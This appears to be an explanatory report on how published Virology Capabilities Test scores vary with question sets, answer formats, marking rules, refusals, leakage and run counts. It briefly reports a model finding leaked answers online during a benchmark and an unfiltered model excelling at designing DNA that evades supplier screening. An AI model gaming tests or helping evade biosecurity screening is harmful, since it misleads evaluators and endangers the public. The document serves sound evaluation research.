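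Meta used only the 101 text-only questions and says it used the multiple-response versions of SecureBio's tests. CWM scored 23.8%, or about 24 of them, and Meta gives the human expert score as 22.0%. Among the comparison models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 25.7%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 27.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%.

Each model's score is an average over repeated runs. Meta required at least 625 prompts for each text-only evaluation, which means at least seven runs of a 101-question test. To calculate the margin of error, Meta randomly sampled questions, with repeats allowed, and then randomly sampled the model's attempts at each one. It did this 1,000 times and measured how much the average score varied. The margin of error therefore reflects both the choice of questions and the variation between attempts. OpenAI's method in its April 2025 card mainly captured the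 variation between attempts.

CWM's margin of error at the 95% level was 6.2 points either way, giving a range of about 18% to 30%. The expert score is well inside that range, so CWM was roughly level with the experts despite its 1.8-point lead. Its differences from Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick are also too small to rank the three models. Only gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead, with a range of about 32% to 49%. Meta shows a margin of zero for the experts, but their score is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of people and questions.

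Meta also checked whether its instructions were lowering the model's scores by trying six system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. On VCT, CWM scored 24.0% with no system prompt and the same when the prompt told it to take a deep breath and work step by step. The lowest score, 20.2%, came with a long prompt that called the model an expert virologist and asked it to brainstorm before answering. The 3.8-point spread is smaller than the margin of error on CWM's main score, so it is weak evidence that one prompt is better than another. Meta ran the main test without a system prompt.

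Meta counted no refusals on VCT from any of the four models, so refusals did not affect the results. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes wrote their multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta used another language model to extract the intended answers before marking. Otherwise, some answers would have been marked wrong because of their formatting.

CWM also scored close to the experts on two newer SecureBio tests. It scored 32.7% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 33.0%, and 31.2% on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, where experts scored 31.0%. These results make it less likely that the VCT result was due to chance.

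Meta asked whether releasing CWM would add to the danger from models that people could already download. It did not treat expert-level performance as a reason to withhold the model. CWM scored no higher than those already available models on the chemical and biological tests, and Meta concluded that its release was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Meta placed CWM in the "moderate" category of its safety framework.

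For VCT, the argument depends mainly on a comparison with gpt-oss-120b, which was already available and scored 17 points higher than CWM. Someone seeking help with virology would have had little reason to choose CWM. But this kind of comparison sets no fixed limit, because each stronger open model raises the score that the next release can reach and still look harmless, regardless of how experts score.

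Meta also assumed that a malicious user would not be skilled at developing language models, so it tested CWM only as released, not after retraining for harmful purposes. Such retraining is possible with any open-weight model, and Meta says it intends to study it in future evaluations.

### Published scores and conditions for Grok and Code World Model

The table lists the VCT scores that xAI and Meta published, converted to percentages where xAI used decimals. None of the documents states whether partly correct answers earned credit. xAI also doesn't report margins of error for VCT or the number of runs.

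| Model and date of card | Score | Questions | Format | Human baseline | Tools | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 API, 20 August 2025 | 60% | Text-only subset | Not stated | 22.1% | Not stated | Safeguards removed |
| Grok 4 Web, 20 August 2025 | 71% | Text-only subset | Not stated | 22.1% | Not stated | Safeguards removed |
| Grok 4 Fast, 19 September 2025 | 54.5% | Text-only subset | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Safeguards removed; reasoning on |
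| Grok 4.1 Thinking, 17 November 2025 | 61% | Text-only subset | Multiple choice; number of answers not stated | 22% | Not stated | Safeguards removed; reasoning on |
| Grok 4, relisted 7 April 2026 | 55% | Not stated | Multiple choice; number of answers not stated | 22% | Not stated | Before safeguards |
| Grok 4.20, 7 April 2026 | 54% | Not stated | Multiple choice; number of answers not stated | 22% | Not stated | Before safeguards; single agent |
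| Grok 4.5, 14 July 2026 | 65.5% | Not stated; test described as multimodal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | High reasoning effort; safeguards not stated in July, "without any" in the other version |
| Grok 4.6, 12 August 2026 | 67.4% | Not stated; test described as multimodal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | High reasoning effort; production safeguards removed |
| Code World Model, 11 May 2026 | 23.8% ± 6.2 | 101, text-only | Multiple-response | 22.0% | Not stated | No system prompt; no refusals |
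| Qwen3-Coder, tested by Meta | 25.7% ± 8.0 | 101, text-only | Multiple-response | 22.0% | Not stated | No system prompt; no refusals |
| Llama 4 Maverick, tested by Meta | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 101, text-only | Multiple-response | 22.0% | Not stated | No system prompt; no refusals |
| gpt-oss-120b, tested by Meta | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 101, text-only | Multiple-response | 22.0% | Not stated | No system prompt; high reasoning effort; no refusals |

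## Which questions were used: the full set, the text-only subset and the 2026 revision

Meta tested its models only on the 101 VCT questions that need no image, and xAI did the same in 2025. OpenAI used all 322 questions for GPT-6 Astra. A model that is better at either text-only or image questions gets a different score on each set, even with the same answer format and marking. The July 2026 revision changed both the full test and its text-only part, which adds two more sets.

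### How the text and image scores combine

Every question counts equally, so a model's score on the original test is a weighted average of its scores on the two kinds of question:

full score = (101 × text score + 221 × image score) / 322

Image questions make up about 69% of the full set. A hypothetical model that got 61% of the text-only questions and 42% of the image questions right would have about 62 and 93 correct answers, or 155 out of 322, for a full-set score of 48%. Its developer could accurately publish either 61% or 48%.

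Two websites that track VCT results give scores that may not be comparable. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page lists only one model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 61%, and calls VCT a text benchmark. TakeOverBench gives 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 and describes VCT as 322 multimodal questions. xAI's score for Grok covers only text questions, so if the Claude score covers the full set, the two models could be equally good despite the 13-point gap.

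A model's text score differs from its full score by 221/322, or a little over two-thirds, of the gap between its text and image scores. If a model does 10 points better on text than on images, its text score is about 7 points above its full score. The invented model has a gap of 19 points, so its text score is 13 points above its full score.

A text score alone is a poor guide to the full score. A model that scored 61% on the text questions would score 19% overall if it got every image question wrong, and 88% if it got every one right. Both extremes are unrealistic, but even if its image score were within 20 points of its text score, its full score could be anywhere from 47% to 75%.

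A model's text-only score also can't be worked out from its full score. A full score of 48%, for example, is compatible with any text-only score. A model could get every text-only question wrong and still reach 48% by answering about 70% of the image questions correctly, or get every text-only question right and need only 24% of the image questions.

### Models with both scores

The best way to measure the gap between text and image scores is for one tester to run the same model on both the full set and the text-only subset. SecureBio did this in April 2026 for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for earlier models. It charted the two scores separately, each averaged over at least ten runs. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full set, with a margin of 0.3 points, and its text-only score appears in a chart. The image score can then be calculated from these two scores with the formula. If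 the text-only score were 60%, for example, the model would have answered about 48% of the image questions correctly.

xAI may also have published both kinds of score for Grok 4. If its later score of 55% covers the full set, the model did about seven points better on text than on images, a much smaller gap than the invented model's. However, xAI does not confirm that it changed the question set, so this is weak evidence about how large the gap usually is.

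Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a VCT score of 52% for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, which is the same as GPT-5.5's score. But Reflection AI used only the text questions of the revised test. If Beam had answered the image questions too, its score on the full revised test could have been anywhere from 20% to 82%. The matching scores are therefore no reason to think that Beam is as good at practical virology as GPT-5.5.

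### Showing the images, leaving them out or dropping the questions

A developer can show the model the image, ask the question without it, or drop the question altogether. The resulting scores measure different things.

Showing the model the image comes closest to what SecureBio wanted to test. But when a model answers wrongly, it may have misread the image, or read it correctly and not known enough virology, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

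This matters for judging risk because a model that fails only at interpreting a photograph of infected cells might still give a good answer if the user described the cells in words. An experienced virologist would probably know what to describe, but a novice might not, so the model's weakness with images would be a real obstacle for a novice.

If the developer asks a question without its image, the model has to work from the description of the experiment and the answer choices. It may still get some questions right, because the text sometimes contains enough information or one answer is more plausible than the others. A score without the images is most useful next to the same model's score with them. If the two are close, the model either doesn't need the images or can't use them.

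This kind of score is easy to misread on its own, because the developer can truthfully say it asked all 322 questions even though the model never saw a picture. The same uncertainty affects SpaceXAI's recent scores, even if they cover all 322 questions. A developer could also count every image question as wrong for a model that accepts only text. The invented model would then score 19%, and most of its apparent weakness would come from the missing images.

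Dropping the image questions avoids these problems and allows a fair comparison between models that accept images and those that don't. Meta excluded multimodal tasks from its entire assessment of Code World Model. Reflection AI dropped VCT's image questions and warned readers not to treat the results as performance on the full multimodal benchmark.

The text-only subset leaves out more than two-thirds of the original test, and its questions may not be typical of the others. Some problems show up mainly in pictures, such as cells that look unhealthy or a gel with a band in the wrong place, and questions about them are probably more common among the image questions. If so, a text-only run changes the mix of virology topics as well as removing the need to interpret images, and a model that interprets images perfectly could still score differently on the two parts.

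The human comparison should also cover the same questions as the model's score. Reflection AI does this by comparing Beam with experts' score on the text-only subset, 21.1%.

### What changed in VCT-V2

SecureBio's revised test, VCT-V2, is dated 24 July 2026. Reflection AI says it has 279 questions, including 107 that can be answered without an image. The table compares it with the original and shows what the invented model would score on each set if it still got 61% of the text questions and 42% of the image questions right.

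| Question set | Text questions | Image questions | Total | Share with images | Invented model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full set | 101 | 221 | 322 | 69% | 48.0% |
| Original, text-only subset | 101 | 0 | 101 | 0% | 61.0% |
| VCT-V2, full set | 107 | 172 | 279 | 62% | 49.3% |
| VCT-V2, text-only subset | 107 | 0 | 107 | 0% | 61.0% |

The invented model gains about 1.3 points on the full set only because the revised test has a smaller share of image questions, on which it scores lower. The gain is proportional to the gap between text and image scores. A model with a 10-point gap would gain 0.7 points, and a model that did better on images than on text would lose a little. So the new mix alone is unlikely to change a score much.

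The choice of which questions to remove could easily matter more than the new mix. The total fell by 43. Suppose SecureBio simply deleted 43 questions and left the others unchanged. The invented model's score would rise from 48% to 55% if it had answered all 43 incorrectly, and fall to 40% if it had answered them all correctly. The true effect on any real model is probably well inside this range.

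SecureBio did more than delete questions. The number of image questions fell by 49, but the text-only subset grew by six, so at least six of its 107 questions were not in the old subset. SecureBio may have written new questions or rewritten some image questions so that they no longer need the picture. The smallest revision that fits these numbers is six rewritten questions and 43 deletions. The revision could have been much larger, because the totals don't show how many questions SecureBio replaced or edited.

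Even a text-only score on the original test is therefore not quite comparable with one on VCT-V2. If the new text-only subset is the old one plus six questions, a model that scored 61% on the old subset could score from about 58% to 63% on the new one.

Reflection AI does not explain why SecureBio revised the test. One likely reason is that models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions. At the test's launch in April 2025, these disagreements had already led SecureBio to consider how to measure progress in subjects where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. If experts rechecked those questions and found some answers wrong or debatable, correcting or removing them would improve the test.

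Such a correction would tend to raise the scores of strong models, because their answers to these questions counted as wrong under the old key. If SecureBio had removed ten disputed questions that the invented model had been marked wrong on, the model's score on the original test would rise from 48.0% to 49.5%. The higher score would be more accurate, but it would look like progress to anyone comparing it with an older model's score on the original test.

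Disputed answers probably aren't the whole explanation. If they were spread evenly over the original test, about 13 of the 43 deleted questions would have been text-only. Instead the text-only subset grew, so much of the revision seems to have concerned the image questions. Perhaps some pictures were too unclear to support one answer, or some questions turned out not to need their picture. This is a guess based on the totals.

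Leaked questions are another possible reason, but they explain the numbers less well. A test-maker worried about leaks would want to replace the affected questions, and there would be no obvious reason for nearly all the removed questions to have images.

Comparing the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the original and new text-only subsets could help show whether the questions became easier. Meta measured 40.7% on the original subset, and Reflection AI tested the model on the new one. Both used the multiple-response format, a high reasoning setting and the same output length limit. But Meta's margin of error was more than eight points either way, so the comparison would reveal only a large change in difficulty.

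OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published six weeks after VCT-V2 came out, still describes the original 322-question test. The name VCT now covers published scores on both versions, as well as OpenAI's older scores on 350 questions.

The sets contain 101, 107, 279, 322 and 350 questions, so the number of questions is usually enough to tell them apart. Reed and colleagues assess system cards with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should report this number. They should also report any departure from a test's standard method, because a different question set can change how hard the test is. For VCT, a developer would also need to say whether the model saw the images.

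### Leakage into training data

Leakage means that test questions, and perhaps their answers, end up in a model's training data. The model can then remember an answer instead of working it out. Learning virology from papers, patents and online forums is not leakage, because VCT is supposed to measure that kind of knowledge.

The text-only subset is easier to run than the full set but more vulnerable to leaks. Suppose 20 of the original text-only questions leaked with their answers, and the invented model learned all of them. It would already have got 61% of these right, so it would gain about eight correct answers. Its text-only score would rise by nearly eight points, but its full score by only 2.4. Leaked text is also more likely to help with text-only questions, because an image question is incomplete without its picture.

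OpenAI says it held out its early set of 350 questions, which protects only against leaks into training data. Holding questions out doesn't make them hard to look up, and even "Google-proof" questions can leak if someone posts them online with their answers.

Developers decontaminate their training data by deleting text that matches known tests. Reflection AI did this for both Beam's initial training data and the tasks it used in later training. A developer that doesn't have the questions can find a leaked copy only if it contains one of SecureBio's canary strings. Decontamination may also miss paraphrased or translated questions.

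Holding a test out also doesn't stop a model with web access from finding answers during the test, as deep research did on OpenAI's hacking challenges. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, for this reason. An improved check found 11 cases in which the model, running as several agents, had reached an unintended solution. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of the 11, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

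The BrowseComp case shows that exposure to an answer doesn't always change the result, since the model could solve most of the problems anyway. But it is weak evidence of how much a leak would matter for VCT, where models have more room to improve. The two kinds of exposure also need different remedies, because turning off web access stops a model from looking up answers but doesn't stop it from using answers it memorised in training.

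A developer can also fit its models to a test without breaking a simple rule against training on the test questions. If it runs VCT on many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, some of that version's lead may be luck. Training on practice questions written in the same style could also raise the score, by teaching the model how such questions usually work.

One way to look for leakage is to compare a model's VCT score with its scores on tests that fewer people have seen. Mueller and Donoughe describe SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and Human Pathogens Capabilities Test as non-public benchmarks. If a model had memorised VCT but not these two tests, its lead over experts should be unusually large on VCT.

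Neither the pre-release GPT-5.5 nor Beam did well enough on VCT, relative to the other two tests, to suggest that it had memorised answers. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the molecular biology test, 64.7% on the human pathogens test and 52.0% on VCT. It beat the expert scores on those tests by about 23, 34 and 30 points respectively. Beam beat them by 15.5, 30 and 31 points.

This evidence is weak, because the tests cover different subjects and a model may know more about some than others. Developers also have access to the non-public tests, so the same leak could affect all three. SecureBio's comparison of shared questions with questions it keeps private is a better check, provided the private questions are equally hard.

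Fear of leakage leaves readers of system cards with less information about the tests. None of the three cards that Reed and colleagues examined included an example question from any of its chemical and biological tests. They accept that publishing test material could contaminate a test, but argue that a single example would preserve many of the benefits of secrecy while showing readers what the questions are like. One leaked question would barely affect VCT scores, adding at most 0.3 points on the original full set or one point on its text-only subset.

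Filtering a model's training data may also leave it knowing less virology and lower its VCT score. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has given several developers lists of dangerous biological topics, which the developers use to filter initial training data. The effect on scores could be small because the test leaves out the most hazardous material, but a broad filter might remove some of the ordinary virology that the test covers.

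## How answers are given and marked

A model's VCT score depends heavily on how it has to answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it picked one answer per question, and 44% on nearly the same questions when it had to find every correct statement.

### One question in three formats

An invented question about baking shows how the formats differ. A baker's dough usually doubles within an hour, but today it has barely risen. The kitchen is at 16 °C instead of the usual 24 °C. A spoonful of the same yeast foamed well in warm sugar water.

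The multiple-response version lists six statements:

- A. The cold kitchen is a likely cause of the slow rise.
- B. The yeast is dead.
- C. The dough will probably rise if the baker waits longer.
- D. More salt would make the dough rise faster.
- E. The dough would rise faster in a warmer place.
- F. The baker can bake the dough now and get the usual loaf.

If the correct answer to a question is A, C and E, a model that picks only A and E gets no credit, although both are correct, because it left out C. A model that picks A, B, C and E also gets no credit, because it included B.

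A single-select version might offer only A, B, D and F, with one correct answer. The model can choose A by recognising it as correct or by ruling out the others. It no longer needs to know that the dough will rise if the baker waits.

The open-ended version has no list. The question is why the dough hasn't risen and what the baker should do, so the model has to come up with the temperature on its own. A grader might require the answer to give the cold as the cause and suggest more time or warmth, and might fail any answer that includes throwing the yeast away.

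### Exact-match scoring

In the multiple-response format, each VCT question has four to ten statements. The score is the share of questions on which the model chose exactly the correct set. Reflection AI gives the formula:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set in the model's answer. 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ] equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they differ at all. Each question counts equally, whether it has four statements or ten.

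The rule that a model must judge every statement correctly magnifies small differences between models. Suppose a model judges each of six statements correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If the probability per statement rises to 0.9, it gets the question right 53% of the time.

Under the same assumptions, o3's 43.8% corresponds to judging about 87% of statements correctly, and GPT-6 Astra's 55.78% to about 91%. The 12-point gap between their scores could therefore come from a difference of less than four points in accuracy on individual statements. One argument for strict marking is that one bad step can ruin an experiment even if the rest of the advice is good. But a partly correct answer may still help someone, and exact-match scoring gives it no credit.

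A model that misunderstands an experiment will probably misjudge several statements about it, so its judgements are not independent. A model that judged 80% of statements correctly could score close to 80% if all its mistakes fell on the same few questions, while one that made exactly one mistake on every six-statement question would judge 83% of statements correctly and score zero. Readers therefore can't work out from the published score how many statements a model judged correctly.

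If the answer key wrongly lists one statement as correct, a model that judges every statement correctly gets no credit for the question. A few disputed VCT questions may have this error.

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the marking rule can affect a score. Xu and colleagues gave 27 models 1,604 questions with several correct answers each, on subjects including law and biomedicine. The best model, o3, had an exact-match score of 41.8%. On average, 87.5% of the options it chose were correct, and it found 81.2% of the correct ones. Xu and colleagues also calculated a partial-credit score by dividing the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that were chosen, correct or both. On that measure, the same o3 answers scored 73.9%.

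Most of the models chose too few options. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, chose about one fewer per question than it should have. About 90% of its choices were correct, but its exact-match score was 18%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models learn to do this from training and testing on questions with a single correct answer. When the prompt gave the number of correct options, the average exact-match score of three models rose from 33% to 54%.

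A multiple-response score may therefore partly measure how well a model chooses the right number of answers. The effect on VCT could be smaller, because the SATA-BENCH questions mostly involve labelling or understanding long texts, and the models tested on them date from 2025 or earlier.

### How often guessing works

A list of k statements has 2ᵏ possible selections, including the empty one. If at least one statement is correct, a model that picks a non-empty selection at random has a 1/(2ᵏ − 1) chance of being right. In the single-select format with k options, a random guess has a 1/k chance.

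| Statements or options | Single-select, blind guess | Multiple-response, blind guess | Exact match if each statement is right 80% of the time | Exact match if each statement is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 6.7% | 41% | 66% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 1.6% | 26% | 53% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 17% | 43% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

If VCT's questions were spread evenly from four to ten answer options, blind guessing would score about 1.9% in the multiple-response format and about 15.7% in a single-select format.

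Models can often do better than random guessing without knowing the subject, because the options themselves contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test with images, it reached 51% without seeing the images either.

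The small model had practised on examples from the same or closely related tests. A model taking VCT should have no such practice if developers obey SecureBio's ban on training. Still, the results show that 25% or 10% can underestimate what a model with no relevant knowledge would score. Clues in the wording probably help less in the multiple-response format, where the model must judge every statement.

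### Why a single-select score can't be converted

Testers have a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share x of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score will be x + (1 − x) × chance. Solving for x gives:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on the single-select virology questions. Corrected for guessing, that score would be 45% if each question had four options and 54% if each had ten. SecureBio later measured 35% for o1 in the multiple-response format, and correcting for guessing lowers that score by about one point. In either case, the corrected single-select score is at least 11 points higher than the corrected multiple-response score.

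The correction does not work as a conversion because it treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model that could always rule out two of four options, but knew nothing more, would get half the questions right by picking at random between the other two. The formula would imply that it knew a third of the answers, although it was never sure of any. The formats also test different knowledge. In the baking example, a model could recognise A as the one correct option and still not know that C is true.

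The scores that Reed and colleagues collected for o1 and o3 are stronger evidence against converting single-select scores to multiple-response scores. Both models scored 59% in the single-select format, but in the multiple-response format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A formula that used only the single-select score would predict the same multiple-response score for both.

The comparison is inexact because OpenAI used the early question set and SecureBio used the final one. But the two sets differ only slightly, so the difference in format probably accounts for most of the nine-point gap.

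Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-select version may have been saturated and so could no longer show o3's improvement. That would fit deep research's score of only 62%, even with web browsing. But it is unclear why scores would level off so far below 100%.

### Tests of the same questions with and without options

Researchers have made cleaner comparisons on other tests, usually by giving the same models the same questions with and without answer options. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with 670 atmospheric science problems in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. The models chose from four options in one version and had to write a program that calculated the answer in the other.

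Removing the answer options reversed the ranking of two models. With options, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 88.1% and GPT-5.5 80.1%. Without them, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 43.3% and GPT-5.5 49.6%. If VCT behaved similarly, a model that leads on single-select questions could fall behind in a harder format.

Ran and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop by correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing and accepting any calculated answer within 20% of the right value. The six models they compared still scored 20 to 39 points higher on multiple choice. Excluding problems with faulty answer keys reduced the difference to between 12 and 27 points. Models had often calculated a wrong value and then picked the option nearest to it. On a virology question, a model could likewise start with a mistaken diagnosis and then pick the correct option because it most resembles that diagnosis.

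Having to write a working program may account for part of the drop. This part was probably small for the stronger models, because they scored about the same on a separate set of problems whether they wrote programs or answered in prose.

The effect of removing answer options varies across other tests. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 11 models answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with and without options. Without them, the average score fell from 66% to 51% and the best score from 91% to 77%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a drop of 9.2 points on MMLU but no significant difference on a test of facts about AI. A reader therefore can't subtract a fixed number of points from a multiple-choice score to estimate what the model would score without options.

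The ranking of the models doesn't always change with the form of the questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots the same 150 questions about the news in both forms. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, but the ranking stayed the same.

Answer options can also lead a model to get a question wrong that it would get right without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested models' understanding of long recordings with and without options. In 19% of cases a model was right only with options, and in 6% it was right only without them. All five models answered one question correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

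All of these studies compare questions that offer answer options with questions that don't. The difference between choosing one answer and choosing several matters most for VCT, but the evidence on it is weaker. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tests models on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and reports average scores of about 94% on single-answer questions and 88% on questions with several answers. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, found the opposite, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high on check-box questions as on single-choice ones. Neither study used the same questions in both formats, so the results may just reflect which questions were easier.

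### How graders mark open-ended answers

None of the developers' cards labels a VCT score as open-ended. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test shows how open-ended answers can be marked, using rubrics that list points an answer must include and errors it must avoid.

When Reflection AI ran World-Class Biology, a jury of three AI models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) marked the answers. Each model compared the answer with SecureBio's reference explanation and rubric, and an answer counted as correct if at least two models accepted it. All three also took the test, so they may have marked some of their own answers. The GPQA-Diamond comparison avoided this by using a panel of five models and barring each from marking its own answers.

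AI graders are much more reliable when they have a correct answer to compare with. Chandak and colleagues tested this on maths problems whose answers software could check. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A grader with just 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the correct answer.

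Chandak and colleagues also compared ordinary multiple-choice marking of the same problems with the automatic check. Agreement between the two was only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options.

Good advice about a failed experiment can take many forms, so it is harder to compare than a short maths answer. Even so, when marking written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, AI graders with a reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. For its own long-form questions about biological threats, OpenAI checked its AI grader against a biosecurity expert and revised the rubric after the expert's comments.

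Ho and Berg report that VCT can be easier for models in open-ended form than in multiple-response form. The baking question suggests why, since an open-ended answer passes if it covers the main points, and the model doesn't have to decide whether salt would help.

### When the software misreads an answer

Before marking a multiple-response answer, the software has to find the chosen letters in the model's text. Mistakes in this step, called parsing, can lower a score even when the model answered correctly.

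Reflection AI found such a fault while running VCT and SecureBio's two similar tests on molecular biology and human pathogens. It used Inspect AI, a program for running evaluations, which gives models a template for their answers. The template contains the placeholder "$LETTERS", which the model is supposed to replace with its choices. Some models replaced the word but kept the dollar sign, so in the baking example they would write "$ACE" instead of "ACE". The software didn't recognise this as an answer and treated it as missing.

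Reflection AI fixed the fault by removing the dollar sign from every model's answers before marking them. It left the exact-match rule unchanged and doesn't report how many answers the fault affected. If a model that should score 52% added the dollar sign to a tenth of its correct answers, it would score about 47%. Other testers who run VCT in the same software without this fix may be underestimating some models.

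A model that reasons at length could also lose points by reaching its limit on tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) before it answers. Reflection AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens per response and gave no credit if the model reached the limit without answering. A developer with a different limit might get a different score.

Xu and colleagues used software to extract the models' answers. It failed in fewer than 3% of cases for larger models, and another AI model and human readers recovered those answers. For smaller models it failed in more than 5% of cases, so Xu and colleagues inferred the models' choices from the probabilities they gave to each option. They also found that the labels on the options affected the results, with three models averaging 35.5% when the labels were numbers and 30.7% when they were lowercase letters.

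## Refusals, tools, repeated runs and the margin of error

Two developers can use the same VCT questions, answer format and marking rule and still publish different scores for the same model. They may differ in how they treat refusals, how long they let the model reason, whether they give it web access, or how they combine repeated runs. Even if they agree on all of this, a test of a few hundred questions has a margin of error of several points.

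### How refusals change a score

Suppose a test of 322 questions has 200 routine ones and 122 that sound more dangerous. A model gets 120 of the routine questions right. It refuses all 122 of the others, though it would get 49 of them right if it answered. Its developer could publish any of four scores.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 120 / 322 | 37.3% |
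| Leave them out (refusal-corrected score) | 120 / 200 | 60.0% |
| Count them as correct | 242 / 322 | 75.2% |
| Test a helpful-only version instead | 169 / 322 | 52.5% |

The helpful-only score is the best measure of what the model knows, as long as the training that removes refusals doesn't change its knowledge. A score that counts refusals as wrong comes closer to what an ordinary user would get. But McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which introduced the STREAM checklist, that reporting only this kind of score can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past its safeguards.

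A second model that knows exactly the same answers but refuses nothing would score 52.5%. It would be 15 points ahead of the first model if refusals count as wrong, and 7.5 points behind if the developer leaves them out. The first model's refusal-corrected score is higher because it covers only the routine questions, which are easier for both models. If the first model had refused the routine questions instead, its refusal-corrected score would have been 40%.

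The way refusals are scored can change how models rank. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested four models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of them. It came last with 79.7% when refusals counted as wrong, and first with 96.6% when they were left out. GPT-5, which refused nothing, scored 96.0%.

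The published totals don't show whether Fable 5 still leads GPT-5 when both are scored only on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered. At least 179 of the questions that Fable 5 refused were answered correctly by all three other models. GPT-5's score on the 1,051 questions could therefore be anywhere from about 95% to 99%, depending on how many of the other refused questions it got right.

Correcting for refusals can leave very few questions to score. When SecureBio tested a pre-release GPT-5.5, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher refusal-corrected scores on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test. But GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of that test and Opus 4 more than 90%. In its charts, SecureBio fades the points for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign for those that refuse more than 90%.

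Even a few refusals can change a ranking when scores are close. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the time. Excluding those refusals raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and moved it from eighth to sixth of 13 models. Reflection AI cautions that scores excluding refusals may cover different questions for different models and should be read together with the raw scores and refusal rates. For VCT, it marked refusals as wrong and didn't count them separately.

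Refusals also distort averages across models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), two of the four models tested on a long-form virology benchmark refused most or all of the prompts, which substantially lowered the average model score.

Refusals have been rarer on VCT than on some of these tests. SecureBio saw none from the pre-release GPT-5.5, and Meta counted none from the four models it tested. GPT-6 Astra, however, appears to have refused about 7% of the questions, judging by its two published scores.

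### Trained refusals and content filters

A model may refuse a request because of its training, or a separate content filter may block the request or the reply. OpenAI disabled its biological content filters while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the launch versions of both models could still refuse because of their training.

SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters or trained refusals. One task was to design DNA sequences that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. The railfree version set a new record on this task, while the launch version refused it outright. Testing only the launch version would not have shown how well the model could do the task.

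When a refusal comes from a filter, the model may already have worked through the question. Okonkwo and colleagues recorded 305 refusals on a set of specialist medical questions. Of these, 266 were empty, but the system had blocked the other 39 even though they contained substantial clinical reasoning.

What counts as a refusal isn't always obvious. During a protein-design test, the pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help, then offered a safer alternative that contained much of the answer. On several tasks, its raw accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it hadn't refused. SecureBio excluded every attempt with a refusal statement from the refusal-corrected score, even if the attempt earned points. This ambiguity is less likely to matter for VCT, where the answer is a short list of letters.

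### Reasoning effort, output limits and tools

Models often score higher when they can do more computation before answering, though not on every test. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Pro runs with roughly ten times the computing budget of GPT-5.5. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, OpenAI reports 39.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 32.3% for GPT-5.5. Both scored below 1% on a much harder test of protein binding.

Neither result shows how much reasoning effort matters for VCT. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at the "xhigh" setting, and Reflection AI used the highest setting available for each model. A developer that used the default setting might get a lower score.

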